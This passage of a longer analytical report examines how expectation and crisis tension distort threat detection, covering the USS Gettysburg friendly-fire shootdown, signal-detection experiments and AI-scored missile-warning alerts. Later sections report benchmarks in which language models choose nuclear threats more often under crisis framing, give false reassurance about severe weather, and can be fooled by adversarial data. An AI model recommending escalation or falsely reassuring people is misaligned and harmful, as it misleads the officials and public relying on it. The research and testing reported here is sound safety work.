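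Within days, the White House's leading theory was that all three objects were commercial or otherwise harmless, and officials knew of no link to China, according to the newsletter *More questions than answers on UFOs* (2023). If that theory was right, all three were false alarms for a crew looking for spy balloons, even though no equipment had failed. The radars had detected real objects, and officers had interpreted most of what they saw correctly.

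### Hours of Houthi attacks before Gettysburg fired

The cruiser USS Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts. On 21 December 2024, the carrier's jets struck targets in Yemen held by the Houthis, an Iran-backed armed movement. The Houthis responded sooner than the crew expected. By the time Gettysburg fired on the carrier's jets, the strike group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones and had reports of more drones, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. Because these attacks were real, the crew had much better reason than the Iranian operator to expect another missile.

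In the early hours of 22 December, as F/A-18 jets were returning to the carrier, Gettysburg's crew mistook one for an anti-ship cruise missile and fired at it. The jet's two crew members saw the missile turn towards them, ejected before it hit, and survived. The cruiser then fired at a second jet, and that missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind it. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the cruiser's crew had also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

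The Navy released a heavily redacted version of its 152-page investigation in December 2025. It uses the word "expectation" mainly about the ship's own equipment. According to the investigation, as quoted by Air Force Times, the watch team acted on "expectation and false belief" that two systems for recognising friendly aircraft were working. These were IFF and Link 16, a radio network through which ships and jets share their positions. Both had been failing for weeks, and Link 16 had been down for about three hours that evening.

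This false belief made silence seem like stronger evidence of a missile than it was. Suppose a working IFF set fails to identify a friendly jet 2% of the time, while a missile never answers. Silence is then 50 times more likely from a missile. If the odds of a missile were 1 to 10 beforehand, silence raises them to 5 to 1, a probability of 83%. But if the set is broken half the time, a friendly jet will be silent about 51% of the time. Silence is then only about twice as likely from a missile, and the probability is 16%. A crew that wrongly trusted its IFF could therefore reason correctly and still overestimate the probability fivefold. A second silence, from Link 16, would seem to confirm the first, although it could also be a fault.

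Some people on the ship must have known that the IFF was unreliable, because sailors told investigators that it failed often. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the watch changed while the jets were returning and that the new operators did not know about the malfunction. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's main radar was covering less of the sky than usual until shortly before the shots, because a helicopter was landing on board, and that the radar aircraft overhead also had problems.

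Gettysburg's crew also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. This may have mattered as much as the IFF, because it removed the most likely harmless explanation for an unknown object flying towards the carrier. Lieutenant Tyler made the opposite mistake at Opana in 1941, when he dismissed a real attack because he was expecting friendly bombers. The object's approach was also poor evidence of an attack, since jets coming in to land fly towards a carrier, as do missiles aimed at it.

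The mistaken belief had ordinary causes. The early Houthi response had forced commanders to reassign jets from striking Yemen to defending the ships, which surprised the cruiser's captain. Some radio messages about returning aircraft went unacknowledged. Gettysburg's crew had taken no part in planning the strike and had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the rest of the group, so they had little experience of how the carrier's jets came and went.

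As with the frigate Sides in 1988, someone elsewhere understood the situation better. At about the time of the first shot, a military lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly markings on what the group had taken for a cruise missile. Someone then radioed the ship to stop shooting, but the officer in charge of the watch did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes.

Investigators put most of the blame on the captain. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that his decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available, and that the investigation also faulted others throughout the chain of command for trusting the ship's technology too much. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training, poor cohesion across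 the group and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning subordinates did not challenge a bad decision firmly enough. Equipment faults also contributed, but the captain could have known about them and allowed for them.

The Navy had a reason to prefer explanations involving training and individuals, but independent evidence supports its view that the faults alone were not enough. A senior officer told reporters that the IFF problem existed across the fleet, and more than thirty US warships had taken part in the same long campaign. If the fault alone usually led crews to fire on friendly jets, the Navy would have had many such incidents.

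The effect of fatigue is harder to judge. The investigation noted that it may have played a role, according to a Business Insider report carried by Ubiratã Online, and Task & Purpose mentions physiological and psychological factors that may have dulled the watch team. Tiredness may have reduced the team's sensitivity while the hours of attack lowered its criterion for firing, but one night's record is not enough to separate the two effects.

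## What experiments show about expectation and detection

An experimenter can show the same signals to people with different expectations and measure whether expectation changes their criterion (how much evidence they demand before reporting a threat) or their sensitivity (how well they tell threats from harmless things). If the experimenter also sets the true odds, Bayes' rule gives the correct answer, so the experimenter can measure the size and direction of people's errors. People often err in the opposite direction from the one the shootdowns suggest, and in several of these experiments they adjusted too little to the odds.

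### Rare targets and common ones

The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues had volunteers search for a target that was sometimes absent. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when one was present in half the searches, but 30% when one was present in only 1% of searches, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) notes that researchers have since found this low-prevalence effect in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers.

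Missing more targets when they are rare is partly rational. Suppose Wolfe's volunteers favoured neither answer when targets were common. Their 7% miss rate then implies a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.95. When the odds against a target rise from even to 99 to 1, the best criterion for reporting one rises by ln(99)/2.95, or about 1.6 standard deviations, and a searcher who moved that far would miss 53% of the rare targets. The volunteers missed 30%, which corresponds to a shift of only about 0.95, or three-fifths of what the change in the odds warranted. That fraction is rough, because it depends on the assumption about bias and because some searchers may have given up early. If warning crews behave in the same way, a crew entering a crisis will lower its criterion by less than it should.

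*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a task with targets in 1% to 30% of trials to one with targets in 40% to 60%. The criterion differed by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while sensitivity differed by 0.13, and the true difference could easily be zero. These standard deviations measure variation between people, so the figures cannot be compared with the ideal shift calculated above. Professionals' criteria shifted about as much as novices'. Time limits made no reliable difference, although the hurried tasks may also have had simpler displays.

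The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8. Effects were larger in the smaller studies, which often means that weak results went unpublished, and Caruso and colleagues could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons.

Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people with targets on 10% or 50% of trials and attributed most of the misses to drifting attention. If they are right, a crisis might improve detection by keeping crews alert, with no increase in false alarms. But inattention should reduce sensitivity, and the pooled results suggest that sensitivity falls little, if at all. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) instead attributes the effect to the amount of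 evidence people need before they accept an item as a target. That study used moving displays, which are closer to a radar screen than still pictures are.

Caruso and colleagues found a much larger shift when experimenters gave people feedback after every trial on whether they had been right. In some tasks without feedback, the effect reverses. Levari and colleagues had people sort items into categories one at a time, and as one category became rarer, people began to include items in it that they would earlier have left out. Missile-warning crews learn within half an hour whether an alert was real, and no alert so far has been. Their situation therefore resembles the experiments with feedback, in which people become most reluctant to report a target.

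Political tension differs from all this in that it changes what a crew believes while the number of real attacks stays at zero. Two of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues reviewed come close to this. Schwark and colleagues falsely told searchers that they had missed some targets, and the searchers lowered their criterion and found more of the real ones. Wolfe's group inserted short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, into a long search for rare ones. The lower criterion persisted after the targets had become rare again, and false alarms rose as well, as *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* points out. In both experiments, people overestimated how common targets were and lowered their criterion too far for the true odds. The second experiment resembles the situation of the Gettysburg crew, who had faced several hours of real missiles and drones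 by the time the friendly jets came back.

### Friend or enemy after a threat

Military researchers have long suspected that expectation leads soldiers to fire on their own side. The British defence ministry asked its scientists whether better information, identification equipment or training would do most to prevent this. Syms (2008) reported that the question was hard to answer because expectation, stress and fatigue interact with the equipment, the terrain and the weather. *Representing the Human Decision Maker in Combat Identification* describes the scientists' computer model of the person making the identification. In the United States, *Training Strategies to Mitigate Expectancy-Induced Response Bias in Combat Identification* (Greitzer and Andrews, 2008) proposed research on training soldiers to resist false expectations. None of these papers measured the effect of a threat briefing.

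Becker, Mortensen and colleagues (2011), in *Signal Detection on the Battlefield*, measured something similar in 249 American students. The students first listened to a recording that asked them to imagine being ambushed in a foreign city, taking revenge for an ambushed friend, or visiting a foreign market. They then saw faces, each with a letter E or F flashed over it for between 10 and 50 milliseconds, and had to say whether the person was an enemy or a friend. The faces were Arab or Western, and angry or neutral. The experimenters stressed that looks had nothing to do with who was an enemy.

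Looks carried no information, so the students should not have adjusted their answers for them. Even after the market recording, they leaned slightly towards calling Arab men enemies, by 0.08 standard deviations on average, and the ambush recording raised this to 0.19. It also removed a tendency to call angry Western faces enemies. Imagined danger changed whom the students suspected, but averaged over all the kinds of face, they were no readier to answer "enemy" after the ambush recording than after the market one.

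The ambush recording also improved sensitivity, in that students who had heard it told the letters apart better than the market group, while those who had imagined revenge did worse. This doesn't fit a simple claim that fear spoils perception, and it suggests that the kind of emotion matters. But this is only one experiment, and Becker and colleagues calculated their scores for each face, not for each student, which makes it harder to know whether other people would respond the same way.

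*Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty* (2024) reports an experiment in which military personnel had to decide whether to shoot at figures that were sometimes hard to make out. In some trials, they also faced the threat of an electric shock. The threat made them respond sooner and feel less confident, but it did not change how well they told friends from enemies. Unclear images made them worse at telling the two apart and more willing to shoot, so they hit more enemies and also more friends.

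A soldier who thinks that missing an enemy is worse than hitting a friend can reasonably shoot more readily at a blurred figure, because how bad each mistake would be and what the soldier expects to see should both count for more when the picture is poor. People may also expect an enemy without being prompted. In *What I don’t know can hurt you* (2024), participants who read about an unidentified bystander in a war zone were more likely to assume the person was an enemy than a civilian.

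### What a dispatcher's message does

Paul Taylor, a former police officer, tested the effect of a single false warning on serving officers in *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force*. The 306 participants came from 18 agencies and had an average of 11 years' experience, according to Force Science News' *How 'dispatch priming' can drive some disastrous shooting decisions*. Each stood alone in front of a simulator screen with a laser pistol and heard a dispatcher describe a man looking into the windows of a house. A third of them heard nothing more, a third also heard that the man appeared to be holding a gun, and the rest heard that he appeared to be talking on a phone.

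The officers then watched a video in which the man had one hand in his jacket pocket. After a few seconds he quickly pulled the hand out and pointed either a phone or a gun at them. Taylor chose the object at random, regardless of what the dispatcher had said.

| Dispatcher's message | Officers who shot the man with the phone |
|---|---|
| Appears to be talking on a phone | 6% |
| Nothing about an object | 28% |
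| Appears to be holding a gun | 62% |

Every officer who saw the gun opened fire, but Taylor noticed that those who had expected a phone did so much later. In a real gunfight, that delay might have got them killed, so the message about the phone also carried a risk, which the table does not show.

It is hard to say whether the officers overreacted. In the experiment the message carried no information about the object, so the ideal response was to ignore it. But the officers could not know that, and on a real call a report of a gun makes a gun more likely. The rise from 28% to 62% corresponds to a shift in criterion of about 0.9 standard deviations. Assuming the officers' sensitivity was about 3, that shift would be right if the odds of a gun were 14 times as high after the message as after the plain call. Real messages may or may not be that reliable. Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac, in *How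 Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot*, note that callers mistake harmless objects for weapons and that some invent a weapon to get a faster response.

All the officers had to decide quickly, so the experiment did not test the effect of having more time. The percentages also don't distinguish officers who shot because they thought they had seen a gun from those who fired before they could tell. Johnson and colleagues approached that second problem with a model in which a person starts with some leaning towards shooting or not shooting, then takes in evidence until there is enough to decide. The model uses both choices and response times, so researchers can estimate the initial leaning separately from how the person takes in evidence.

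Researchers applied the model to racial bias in decisions to shoot. Among untrained civilians who had no advance information, the race of the man in the picture affected how they took in evidence about the object. Among sworn officers, race affected only the initial leaning, and they shot Black and White targets at similar rates. Telling either group the man's race beforehand removed the bias. But *Modeling police officers’ deadly force decisions in an immersive shooting simulator* (2025), a later experiment with 659 Milwaukee officers in a realistic simulator, found that officers mistakenly shot unarmed Black suspects more often than White ones when the suspects were not behaving antagonistically. In the model, the difference came from how officers took in the evidence. The Milwaukee result suggests that an expectation can affect how trained people read what is in front of them, although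 a racial stereotype differs from a political crisis.

### Bending evidence towards the favourite

Under Bayes' rule, a prior belief should not affect how people interpret new evidence. The psychologist J. Edward Russo argues that it routinely does, because people want their beliefs to fit together and so read new evidence as agreeing with the explanation they already favour. He calls this information distortion, and it is a laboratory counterpart of the scenario fulfillment that investigators suspected aboard Vincennes. In *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, their introduction to a collection that includes Russo's paper, Mandel, Navarrete and colleagues (2019) summarise his argument as saying that people obey the rule only in contrived problems that leave them no way to break it.

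Even a slight distortion can add up over many reports. In a hypothetical case, an officer puts the odds of an attack at 2 to 1, then reads ten reports that favour neither attack nor peace. If the officer treats each report as multiplying the odds of an attack by 1.2, the odds rise to about 12 to 1, and the probability rises from 67% to 93%. An officer who expected peace and distorted the reports in the same way would become too sure of peace.

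The experiment closest to missile warning found little sign that expectations distorted how people read new reports. In *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems*, a study for the US Air Force, Edwards (1966) trained 34 students to assess the danger of war in an imaginary 1975. In each of 18 scenarios, they started from odds of 5 to 1 in favour of peace, read 60 reports from early-warning radars, reconnaissance satellites and spies, and compared each of five possible wars with continued peace. Edwards checked whether the odds a student had reached affected how that student read the next report. For 28 of the 34, the relationship was close to zero, and its direction varied between students.

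The two findings may be compatible. Edwards made successive reports almost unrelated to each other, which the students found unnatural, and taught them that most reports had almost no value as evidence. If people distort evidence to keep a story coherent, they have little reason to distort unrelated reports, but a crew in a crisis has more reason to do so because it already has a story.

### When people adjust too little

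The students in that experiment made a different error. One group judged each report separately while a computer updated the odds, as in the CIA's trial. The others combined the reports in their heads and gave their running estimate as odds, as a probability, or as a fair price for insurance against war. The insurance task was meant to resemble how commanders assessed threats at the time.

| Computer-combined odds of war | Students giving odds | Students giving probabilities | Students pricing insurance |
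|---|---|---|---|
| 99 to 1 | 4.0 to 1 | 4.6 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 |
| 19 to 1 | 2.0 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 1 to 1 | 1 to 1.7 | 1 to 1.3 | 1 to 1.9 |

The unaided groups thought war only somewhat more likely than peace after seeing reports that, by the students' own judgment of each one, should have made it almost certain. The true odds in an invented world were unknown, so the computer's figures might have been too extreme. But people's estimates were also too moderate in simpler tasks with a known answer. In *Conservatism in complex probabilistic inference*, Phillips, Hays and Edwards (1966) showed people simulated radar data along with the prior probability of each possible explanation. When the correct answer was 95%, they typically said between 50% and 75%, and when it was 1% they might say 15%. Part of the gap may be reluctance to give extreme numbers, since other volunteers came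 closer to the right answer when they could reply in odds.

Edwards also reports a task in which 64 students each received 60 pieces of evidence and judged which of four possibilities was true. Half of them read reports about an enemy's preparations and judged which kind of attack was coming. The other half saw marked matchsticks and judged which of four imaginary urns they came from. By the end, 63 of the 64 had picked the most likely possibility, but on average they had moved towards it too slowly. The two versions gave much the same result, so the warlike setting did not make people quicker to draw conclusions.

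This error matters because strategic warning reaches a crew as a series of such reports. In the illustrative crisis used earlier, the evidence raised the odds of attack a thousandfold, so an alert meant a 49% chance of attack. The students who gave running odds moved them about 0.42 times as far as the computer did on a logarithmic scale. A crew that did the same would raise the odds only about 18-fold and would put the chance of attack after an alert at about 2% instead of 49%.

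Repetition can have the opposite effect. In another paper that Mandel and colleagues introduce, Fiedler and colleagues found that merely hearing the same information several times distorted people's judgements, and that people had difficulty preventing this. One intercepted message quoted in five briefings might therefore influence a crew more than five separate pieces of weak evidence, though no experiment described here compared the two directly. Taylor's officers likewise reacted strongly to one clear message about the man they were about to meet.

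### From volunteers to warning crews

In most of the rare-target experiments that Caruso and colleagues combined, a target appeared in 2% to 5% of trials, and very few experiments went below 1%. A volunteer who completes a thousand trials at 1% sees about ten targets and learns what they look like. No missile-warning crew has seen a nuclear attack on its own country, so crews' expectations have to come from briefings, exercises and false alarms. Nobody knows whether the criterion keeps shifting in the same way when the chance of a target falls from one in a hundred to one in millions.

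Taylor's experiment is closer to a crew's situation in this respect, because each officer made one decision without practising on hundreds of similar ones. But the officers worked alone, as did the students who read reports about war. Aboard Vincennes, the mistaken altitude spread over a voice circuit where several people could hear and repeat it. Experiments on individuals cannot show whether colleagues would have caught such an error or reinforced it.

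Low stakes are a more serious problem, since a volunteer who makes a mistake loses a point or at worst gets a shock. Two studies in the volume edited by Mandel and colleagues, one medical and one using gambles, suggest that fear can have opposite effects. In the medical study, worry influenced people's treatment recommendations after a test result when the disease was cancer, while the likelihood of disease counted for more when it was high blood pressure. In the other, frightened people who were good with numbers gathered more information before choosing. A crew that believed it had minutes to live might neglect the probabilities or search harder for a reason to doubt the alert.

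Edwards had planned to include the most alarming kind of alert, a radar report of a high-confidence missile track with a predicted point of impact. In trial runs, students who saw an alert for a missile headed to New York could not accept that the next intelligence report did not mention the city's destruction. The alerts disrupted the simulation so badly that the experimenters removed them.

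## AI-generated alerts during a conflict

In Edwards's experiment, people judged each warning report and a computer only combined their judgements. Armed forces now want artificial intelligence (AI) to judge the evidence as well, so that a crew would receive an alert with a score. Fear does not affect software in a crisis, but every such score depends on how likely an attack was assumed to be beforehand. A crew that does not know this assumption can trust the alert far too much or far too little.

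### What is in use and what is planned

Cold War missile-warning software matched heat sources to known missile signatures using rules that engineers had written by hand. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, distinguish such rule-based programs from machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples. They thought cautious governments would be slow to use machine learning in nuclear operations because it had too many known weaknesses.

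Governments have since moved some way towards it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* reports that the United States is applying AI to some components of nuclear command, control and communications, a field that includes early warning. This does not establish that AI already helps decide whether a missile attack is real. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, telling the Senate in March 2025 that the command "will use" AI to speed up human decisions.

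Saalman also reports that a Chinese state-owned missile manufacturer began developing software in 2015 to recognise targets by combining data from several radars. Researchers at the Chinese air force's Early Warning Academy have reportedly used AI to predict the course of hypersonic missiles. It is unclear whether Chinese warning crews rely on either. China publishes little about its nuclear command system, so Saalman worked largely from technical journals, news and industry reports. Indian official statements on military AI mostly concern borders and terrorism.

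The most detailed American project is still a plan. Peck (2026) reports in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit gave companies until 24 September 2026 to propose software that would combine radar, satellite images, live video and classified intelligence reports into "confidence-scored alerts". The software should produce results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. The alerts could go to an analyst who approves each step, to a person who supervises and can intervene, or directly to another machine.

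AI in Golden Dome, the missile shield the United States is building, is also at the planning stage. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior officers see a key role for AI in the shield's command system. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the first large tests checked software and the links from sensors to weapons.

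### What a 99% score means

A classifier is a program that sorts its inputs into categories. A warning classifier might give a radar track or satellite image a score of 99% for "attack". That score is the chance that an attack is under way only if attacks are as common on the operator's watch as they were in the program's training examples, but an operator will naturally read it as that chance.

Attacks are almost certainly more common in a warning program's training data than in reality. If only one training example in 10,000 were an attack, a program could label every example "no attack" and be right 99.99% of the time. Engineers therefore often add attacks until the two kinds of example are about equal in number, which forces the program to learn to tell them apart. They have no real examples of a nuclear attack, so they must use missile tests and simulations, and they choose how many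 to include.

The correction for a changed prior follows from Bayes' rule:

corrected odds = odds given by the score × (prior odds now / odds of attack in the training data)

A score of 99% is odds of 99 to 1, and the odds of attack in a balanced training set are 1 to 1, so the score multiplies the prior odds by 99. In the illustrative crisis used earlier, the prior is 1 in 10,000 per ten-minute window, or odds of 1 to 9,999. The corrected odds are 99 × 1/9,999, or 0.0099, so the chance of attack is about 1%.

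If such a score appears in 99 of every 100 attacks and in one of every 100 harmless windows, then 10,000 crisis windows that include one real attack will produce about a hundred false alarms.

The same score means something quite different if the engineers used another mixture:

| Attacks in the training data | Likelihood ratio behind a 99% score | Chance of attack in calm | Chance of attack in crisis |
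|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99 | 0.001% | 1% |
| 10% | 891 | 0.009% | 8% |
| 1% | 9,801 | 0.1% | 49% |
| 0.1% | 98,901 | 1% | 91% |

An officer who needs a 95% probability of attack before acting in the crisis would need a score of about 99.9995% from the program with the balanced training set. A screen that rounds to whole numbers would show that score as 100%. It would also show 100% for a score of 99.6%, which means about a 2% chance of attack.

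The formula also assumes that the score matches the share of attacks among training examples with that score. If only 90 of every 100 training examples that scored 99% were attacks, the correct odds for that score are 9 to 1, and the chance of attack in the crisis drops from 1% to 0.09%. Engineers can check this assumption for mid-range scores, but they would need an enormous number of examples to check it at the extreme scores on which a missile crew would act.

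### When war changes the signals

Changing the prior is not enough in wartime, because attacks and harmless events both look different from the way they looked in the training data. Airliners leave their usual routes, jamming interrupts radio replies, and damaged sensors send bad data. Decoys and falling debris clutter the radar picture. The battery that shot down Flight PS752 produced wrong bearings, and a classifier that received them would have gotten the airliner's position wrong, as the operator did.

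Suppose, as an invented example, that 90% of attacking aircraft fail to answer a radio query, compared with only 1% of harmless aircraft in peacetime. Silence then has a likelihood ratio of 90. If jamming raises the 1% to 20%, the ratio falls to 4.5. With a prior of 1 in 100, a program that still uses the peacetime figure will put the chance of attack at 48%, when the correct figure is about 4%. The officer cannot fix this by adjusting the prior, because the prior was right and the error comes from the outdated peacetime figure.

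An enemy who knows what the program looks for can make it miss a real attack or raise a false alarm. Horowitz and colleagues warned that specially designed false data can lead a neural network, the kind of program behind most modern AI, to report a wrong answer with high confidence. They knew of no complete remedy in 2019. An opponent has the strongest reason to try this during a war, when people are also most likely to believe a false alarm.

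Recent conflicts have produced many launches of shorter-range missiles, and engineers can use the data to retrain a program. This should help air-defence crews more than the people who watch for a nuclear attack. Even with better data, false reports will remain. The 2011 rulebook that Hayes analysed describes the northern lights, solar glare and interference as noise that can resemble a launch, and says that their contribution to false reports can be adjusted but "can never be eliminated".

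### Scores that already include the crisis

A program that also reads intelligence or news takes in political tension directly. This may improve its estimate, because tension changes the chance of attack. The difficulty comes when an officer has to decide how to act on the result.

Suppose the screen shows a 9% chance of attack. If the program used only its sensors and a peacetime prior, the officer should multiply the odds by a thousand to allow for the illustrative crisis, which gives 99%. If the figure already accounts for the crisis, it should stay at 9%. An officer who guesses wrongly will either count the tension twice or ignore an almost certain attack. If the program gives the crisis some unknown weight, the officer has no good way to correct the figure.

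The Pentagon's planned software would combine classified intelligence reports with radar data, so it could have this problem. Peck does not suggest that each alert would separate the two, but the project is at an early stage and its engineers could still require that.

Warning centres already deal with a simpler form of repetition. Hayes describes how the US system sends the same sensor message by two routes, a fast one and a slower one built to survive an attack. A computer at the receiving end deletes the second copy, which it can do because the system tracks each message. Ten intelligence reports that all stem from one minister's speech carry no label linking them, so a program may treat them as ten pieces of evidence.

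A program could even mistake the effects of its own alerts for new evidence. An alert might lead commanders to raise the readiness level, other agencies might report the change, and the program might then count those reports as further signs of war. KGB headquarters created a similar loop with RYaN. If three such rounds each doubled the odds, the program's estimate of the chance of attack would rise from 9% to 44% without any new sensor evidence.

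Current AI may also be weakest at interpreting political evidence. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) describes a test in which language models, programs trained to produce text, judged the early stages of the 2026 Middle East conflict using only information that was public at each moment. They often reasoned well about military posture and material limits. They were less reliable where many actors were involved and the politics was ambiguous, as in most crises.

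### Following the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking other evidence. Horowitz and colleagues feared that people in a crisis would defer to a warning system rather than use their own judgement, especially if it was hard to see how the system worked.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how people use advice from AI in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from either a human or an AI adviser. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. People's reliance on the adviser also depended on how difficult the task was and how competent the experimenters had made the adviser sound.

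A crew that has taken a short course on a new system might be in that overconfident middle group. But the participants in the experiment were members of the public who faced no risk or political crisis. A closer parallel is the crew of the cruiser Gettysburg, who trusted faulty identification equipment after hours of real attacks. But that equipment was not AI, and one night is too little evidence to tell how much the attacks increased the crew's trust.

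Tension could make an officer more willing to let a machine decide or more determined to check it. It also makes some of the machine's alerts easier to accept than others. An officer who already expects an attack has much more reason to question a score of 1% than a score of 99%. The officer would then follow the machine only when it confirmed that expectation, which would look like automation bias in the record but would be caused by expectation bias.

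### Language models under crisis framing

Experimenters could directly test whether tension distorts an AI system's reading by giving it the same ambiguous radar track twice, once with a calm briefing and once with a briefing that war is near. Each time, they would ask how likely the track would be if the aircraft were harmless, and how likely it is that the aircraft is attacking. The first answer should stay the same unless the briefing includes a reason for harmless aircraft to behave differently. The second should change by the amount that Bayes' rule requires.

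Published tests of language models seem to have asked mainly what a government should do. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 76 invented crises. Each crisis had a plain version and two with added sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and raising a nuclear strike as a possible response. Each model answered every prompt five times, choosing between no escalation and the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force.

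When the extra sentences described a strategic strike, three models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often, by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT and 4.1 for GLM. For the other five, the change could have been due to chance. Almost all of the nuclear answers were threats. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in 2% or more of its answers.

This is evidence that crisis language can change a model's choices, but not that it distorts how the model interprets evidence. A state whose survival is at risk may have good reason to make threats it would otherwise avoid, so a lower decision threshold could explain the whole effect. The extra sentences also mentioned a nuclear strike, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of danger from the effect of suggesting a strike. The model also had no option to ask for more information, as a sensible officer often would.

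Inconsistent answers may be a bigger practical problem than framing. All five runs of the same prompt gave the same answer in only 43% of the escalation cases. In 24% of those cases, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked once would not know that a second try might give the opposite advice. Asking five times would reveal the disagreement, but five matching answers would not be independent confirmation, because they would all come from one program with the same faults.

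Other experiments confirm that wording matters, but their results differ on how dangerous it is. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models played the last round of a contest between two invented countries, only one of which had nuclear weapons. The first nine rounds were fixed, and only the language varied. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

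*An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) found that models took more risks when a geopolitical choice was about avoiding losses than when it was about making gains. People tend to do the same. Yet in more than 700 valid decisions in English, the models chose escalation, the most dangerous option, only once. In the game used for the Japanese-language test, the nuclear power could not suffer retaliation, which may have made a strike look unusually attractive. We can't tell from these experiments how a model inside a military system would behave, because its instructions, data and training would differ, and developers have already replaced several of the models tested.

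*False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers replayed real weather cases to a language model, with and without the official US alerts. Without the alerts, under a neutral prompt, 38% of the model's answers implied that conditions were calm when an alert was in force. Telling the model to disclose that it could not see alerts did not help. A military system that lost a data link might likewise report that there was no threat.

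When given the alerts under the same prompt, the model never gave false reassurance, but it raised some alarm on 87.5% of quiet days. Even if it had raised one on every dangerous day, an alarm would have been only 1.14 times as likely on a dangerous day as on a quiet one, so it would have carried almost no information. Adding one sentence to a short prompt substantially reduced the false alarms. Like an officer's briefing, that sentence changed how readily the system reported danger while the weather data stayed the same. Whoever writes the prompt for a military system would have similar influence, and might well rewrite it during a crisis.

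### Whether a human in the loop helps

Governments usually answer these worries by promising to keep a person involved, or "in the loop". In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States made this promise for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Warning informs that decision, so on a plain reading the promise covers warning too. Saalman notes that the Trump administration has neither repeated the policy in a new review nor explicitly withdrawn it. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but China returned to the vaguer phrase "relevant weapon systems" in a policy paper a year later.

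Supporters of a human check point out that people can use context the machine lacks. Horowitz and colleagues call automation brittle because a program that works well in familiar conditions may fail in new ones without any sign of a problem. A person can phone another command post, remember that a sensor was under repair, or refuse to act.

Critics reply that the same briefings that make the machine more likely to report an attack also lead the operator to expect one. The objection is strongest where the operator sees only a score. Someone who approves a 99% alert because there is a crisis has added no evidence, and the approval may give commanders the false impression that two independent assessments agree. The operator also has little time. Horowitz, who later helped write Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons, objects to the word "loop" because it suggests that people continuously supervise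 a weapon until it strikes, which is often impossible.

Past cases give mixed evidence on whether people judge warnings better than machines. Aboard Vincennes, a program that compared the spoken reports with the recorded altitude would have caught the false report that the aircraft was descending. On Gettysburg, the equipment was faulty and people trusted it. Petrov is the usual example in favour of human judgement, but he knew how many missiles the satellite had reported, which gave him more to go on than a score.

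A person who shares the program's heightened expectation of an attack during a crisis can still be a useful check on its alerts. If an attack really has become more likely, both should use the higher prior probability. But the person needs separate evidence, such as the raw image or a second sensor that the program did not use. Agreement between them adds little evidence if both judgements have the same cause, as when two satellites send data through one faulty computer.

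A person can also reduce the danger by requiring more certainty before acting, as Petrov may have done, even without judging the evidence any better. Such a person will stop some false alarms from going further but will also delay some real warnings. That is a good trade-off when deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons, but it may not be for an air-defence crew with a missile thirty seconds away.

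AI might also improve the human check by leaving more time for it. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* says that many experts who fear a smaller human role also expect AI to improve early warning and make tracking more consistent. Chinese writers are similarly divided. Saalman cites one who argues that AI could reduce misjudgement by making early warning more reliable, and another who fears that officers will doubt an opaque system in an emergency.

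In the earlier calculation, based on Barrett and colleagues' model of false alarms, officers with 3.25 minutes to decide failed to explain 40% of alarms in time. If AI cut the average time needed to explain an alarm from 3.5 minutes to two, that share would fall to 20%. But if the same system also raised twice as many alarms, just as many would remain unexplained when time ran out. Commanders could also lose the benefit by using the faster system to justify a shorter deadline.

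### Would a program have noticed five missiles?

Petrov doubted the warning partly because it showed only five missiles. A classifier trained only to recognise single launches could not have taken that number into account, because it would have scored each reflection of sunlight separately.

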